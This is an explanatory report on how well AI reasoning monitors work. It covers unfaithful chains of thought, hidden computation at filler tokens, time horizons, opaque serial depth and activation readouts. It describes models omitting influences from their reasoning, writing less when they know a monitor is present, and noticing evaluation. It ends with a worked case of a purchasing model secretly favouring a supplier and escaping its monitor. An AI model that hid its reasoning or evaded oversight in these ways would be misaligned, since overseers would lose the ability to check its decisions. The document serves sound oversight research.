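Written reasoning can omit or misstate what produced the answer. Brauer and colleagues review tests in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. When reasoning models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time in some settings and much more often in others. The depth limit doesn't prevent these omissions, because following a hint takes hardly any computation.

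The text can also be accurate but redundant. According to Baherwani and colleagues, who call this performative reasoning, Boppana and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a model's final answer can be decoded from its activations far earlier in the chain of thought than a monitor can detect it. The model may have settled on the answer by then, or the decoder may be predicting it from partial work, much as a probe can add two numbers that the model has only copied. Redundant reasoning is still useful to a monitor, but a length penalty could remove it without lowering accuracy, so nothing would alert the developer to the loss.

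Filler contains no reasoning, but in a synthetic task it helped Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a simple unstated side condition without losing accuracy on its main task. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would defeat a monitor in a realistic case.

These situations call for different checks:

| What the model writes | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that omits or misstates an influence | Whether the answer changes when the suspected influence is added or removed |
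| Accurate reasoning that it didn't need | Whether it gives the same answer when the text is cut short |
| No reasoning | How well it does on similar tasks when it has to answer at once |

The last check is the only one that doesn't need any written reasoning to start from, and researchers have developed it furthest.

### How long a task a model can do without writing

Accuracy without written reasoning depends on how hard the problems are, so scores from different tests are difficult to compare. Researchers therefore convert them into a time horizon. They estimate how long each problem would take a person, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A suitable curve is

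P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / H)ᵇ )

where t is the time a person would need, H is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. With b = 1, the odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. A model with a horizon of 4 minutes would then solve 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of 16-minute problems.

Greenblatt's estimates from December 2025 used the competition problems described earlier. With each problem repeated five times in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. AISI's figures of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for earlier models come from different problems, so they can be reliably compared only with each other.

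That comparison is a nearly sevenfold increase, or about 2.7 doublings. The factor of about 1.3 that Greenblatt found for filler or repetition is only 0.4 doublings. Unless filler helps newer models much more, an overseer should worry less about filler than about how much a new model can do without extra positions.

Time horizons are an imperfect guide to what a model must write. A task that takes a person a long time may require few sequential steps from a model. Adding 100 numbers is an example, if the model adds pairs of numbers in parallel. Results on competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to planning or deception. And the measured time horizon is closer to a lower bound than an upper limit, because a better prompt or some fine-tuning might bring out more ability.

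### Counting the steps between readable points

A time horizon also requires a finished model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure that depends only on the design, which they call opaque serial depth. They break the network down into elementary operations and count the longest chain of them between one readable point and the next, where the readable points are normally the input and output tokens:

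opaque serial depth = the maximum over readable nodes u of [ the minimum over circuits C that compute u of the longest path in C ]

Each circuit C starts from earlier readable nodes. It has a size limit because otherwise a table of all possible inputs and answers would make any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds on the minimum depth.

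A neuron with four inputs multiplies each input by a weight (one step, since the multiplications run in parallel), adds the four products in pairs (two steps), and applies a simple function to the sum (one step), so its depth is 4. This kind of counting gives a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, each at its maximum text length.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

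depth ≈ L · ( 4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17 )

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual stream vector, S the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a 60-layer model with d = 8,192 and a prompt of 3,000 tokens. The depth is 60 × (52 + 12 + 17) = 4,860. The formula then gives the following for some changes to the set-up:

| Change | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 4,860 |
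| 100 dots before the answer | 4,860 |
| 100 written tokens before the answer | 4,860 |
| A prompt of 131,072 tokens | 5,160 |
| 100 steps that pass vectors back to the first layer instead of tokens | 486,000 |

Written tokens allow a much longer computation, but they don't increase this measure because each one is a readable point. The last row is latent reasoning, where the model feeds its own activations back to the first layer. This change concerns Sheffield and colleagues most. They find that no open model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that the figure has grown slowly in recent years. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times per token, could have a depth anywhere between those of written and latent reasoning.

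The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 608,016 if the information carried from one pass to the next is unreadable, and at 23,571 if it is readable. The comparable ordinary Gemma model has a depth of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep in the first case and 1.1 times as deep in the second.

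Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases in advance. They count a point as readable if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, has no new symbols to choose from, and still treats the output as the same kind of data. The 64 invented symbols that Ramji and colleagues added to Qwen3 fail this test. But text that has become garbled during ordinary training passes, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

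Depth also doesn't measure ability. Most of the 4,860 steps are additions inside matrix multiplications, which can't be converted into minutes of human work. The method can also produce figures that are too high. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to long chains of operations that each take very little compute, and they consider this a flaw in their definition. They also allow different elementary operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two groups' numbers aren't comparable. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's.

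GPT-6 Astra shows why an overseer needs to measure both a model's depth and how long a problem it can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this may have contributed to its lower monitorability. Either way, it is far shallower than a model with latent reasoning, yet it can do much longer problems without writing out its reasoning than the models AISI had tested before.

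### Evidence from late 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where such changes come from. It studies two properties that should make a model harder to monitor, which are how well it reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, called controllability. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity at the end of pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and pretraining aims to lower it, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while building more capable models. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

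The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They call both properties imperfect proxies. This limitation especially matters for the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, since a model with that ability may still write out every step.

AISI tested controllability by asking models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described low controllability as reassuring. Because AISI explicitly told the models to omit the content, the test shows what they can do but doesn't measure how often they omit content in ordinary use.

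The tests may also affect what models write. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. So an overseer can't assume that a model's reasoning in a test resembles its reasoning in normal use.

In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts, predicted some of this decline. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

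Developers' own safety claims also depend on whether written reasoning is enough to oversee a model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for the model, points out that key evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitoring its chain of thought. That evidence is weaker for a model with a long time horizon, even if the monitor finds as few problems as before. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers make such a report to the EU's AI Office.

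### Reading activations as well

Activations can show steps that the text doesn't. Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline that recovered most of the hidden values at filler tokens. They suggest judging monitorability from a model's whole computation instead of only its tokens. Whether this works for an overseer depends on their access to the activations, the kind of computation, and the resources required.

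Access is the simplest obstacle. A customer or regulator who uses a closed model through an online service receives only text, so they would need the developer to run the readout or provide the activations.

The hidden steps must also have names, and a vague preference or a sense that one plan is riskier than another may not have one. Brauer and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that divide cleanly into such steps.

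Reading the upper 30 layers of DeepSeek V3 at every position would add roughly three quarters to the computation needed to run the model, not counting the judge that interprets the lists. This is substantial but manageable. The model has 61 layers, a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, and a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. Reading one layer at one position takes about 2 × 7,168 × 129,000 ≈ 1.8 billion operations, so reading 30 layers takes about 55 billion. The model itself uses about 37 billion parameters per token, or 74 billion operations. Saving the residual stream at those layers for a transcript of 30,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 13 gigabytes. A linear probe for one known property takes far less computation, but it can detect only the property it was trained on.

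Filler is also an unusually easy case because the tokens have no content, so a word like "boron" stands out in the readout. Over ordinary text, the readout would also contain the topic and likely next words, so a hidden step would be harder to pick out. Researchers did pick out the arithmetic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was doing while copying a sentence, but they knew which calculation to look for.

False alarms are another untested problem. If one transcript in 10,000 involves misconduct, a readout that catches every such case but also flags 1% of harmless transcripts would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Brauer and colleagues measured how often their pipeline recovers a value from a known type of task, which is little evidence of how often it would flag harmless transcripts. For now, activation readings seem most useful for investigating transcripts that already look suspicious,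 and for checking whether a model does hidden work on a particular kind of task.

### A worked judgement

Suppose a company uses a model to choose suppliers and place orders. The model writes its reasoning before each order, and another model reads it. The company worries that the model might favour a supplier because of a remark in an email, a decision that would take a person perhaps 30 seconds. It also worries that the model might plan months of orders that benefit this supplier while keeping every department within budget, which would take a skilled planner about four hours.

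We can apply the formula for time horizons with b = 1, once with a horizon of 6 minutes and once with 40. This relies on the rough assumptions that AISI's figures are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and that ability in mathematics carries over to purchasing.

| Computation | Time for a person | Success without writing, 6-minute horizon | Success without writing, 40-minute horizon |
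|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a supplier | 30 seconds | 92% | 99% |
| Planning months of orders | 4 hours | 2% | 14% |

Written reasoning was never enough to rule out the simple favouritism, even with the weaker model. The company should test for it directly by giving the model the same choice with and without the remark and comparing the orders.

For the long plan, suppose that the monitor recognises 95% of plans that the model writes out. To be cautious, also suppose that the model avoids writing whenever it can, and that it always succeeds when it does write. The share of plans that the monitor misses is then

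missed = u + (1 − u)(1 − c)

where u is the success rate without writing and c is the share of written plans that the monitor recognises. With the 6-minute horizon, the monitor misses 0.024 + 0.976 × 0.05 ≈ 7%. With the 40-minute horizon, it misses 0.143 + 0.857 × 0.05 ≈ 19%.

A better text monitor would eliminate a much smaller fraction of the company's missed cases with the stronger model. Raising c to 99% reduces the missed share from 7% to 3% at the shorter horizon, but only from 19% to 15% at the longer one, because most of the remaining cases have no text to read. If an activation readout caught half of the unwritten plans, the missed share at the longer horizon would fall to 11% even with the original monitor. No one has shown that a readout can do this for plans, so the company shouldn't count on it yet.

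These percentages describe what could happen if the model tried, not how likely it is to try. They also concern a plan the model completes in one go. A model with a 40-minute horizon can't simply chain six such stretches into a four-hour plan, because in a standard transformer the result of one stretch can return to the first layer only as text, where the monitor may see it. If the model's supplier switched to latent reasoning, this protection would disappear, and the company would have to measure the time horizon again before relying on the monitor.

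Given these numbers, I would not accept written reasoning as the only safeguard for either concern. The company could reasonably keep the monitor for the long plan if it also capped the size of each order and had a person compare spending across suppliers every month. A plan that runs for months has to show up in the orders.
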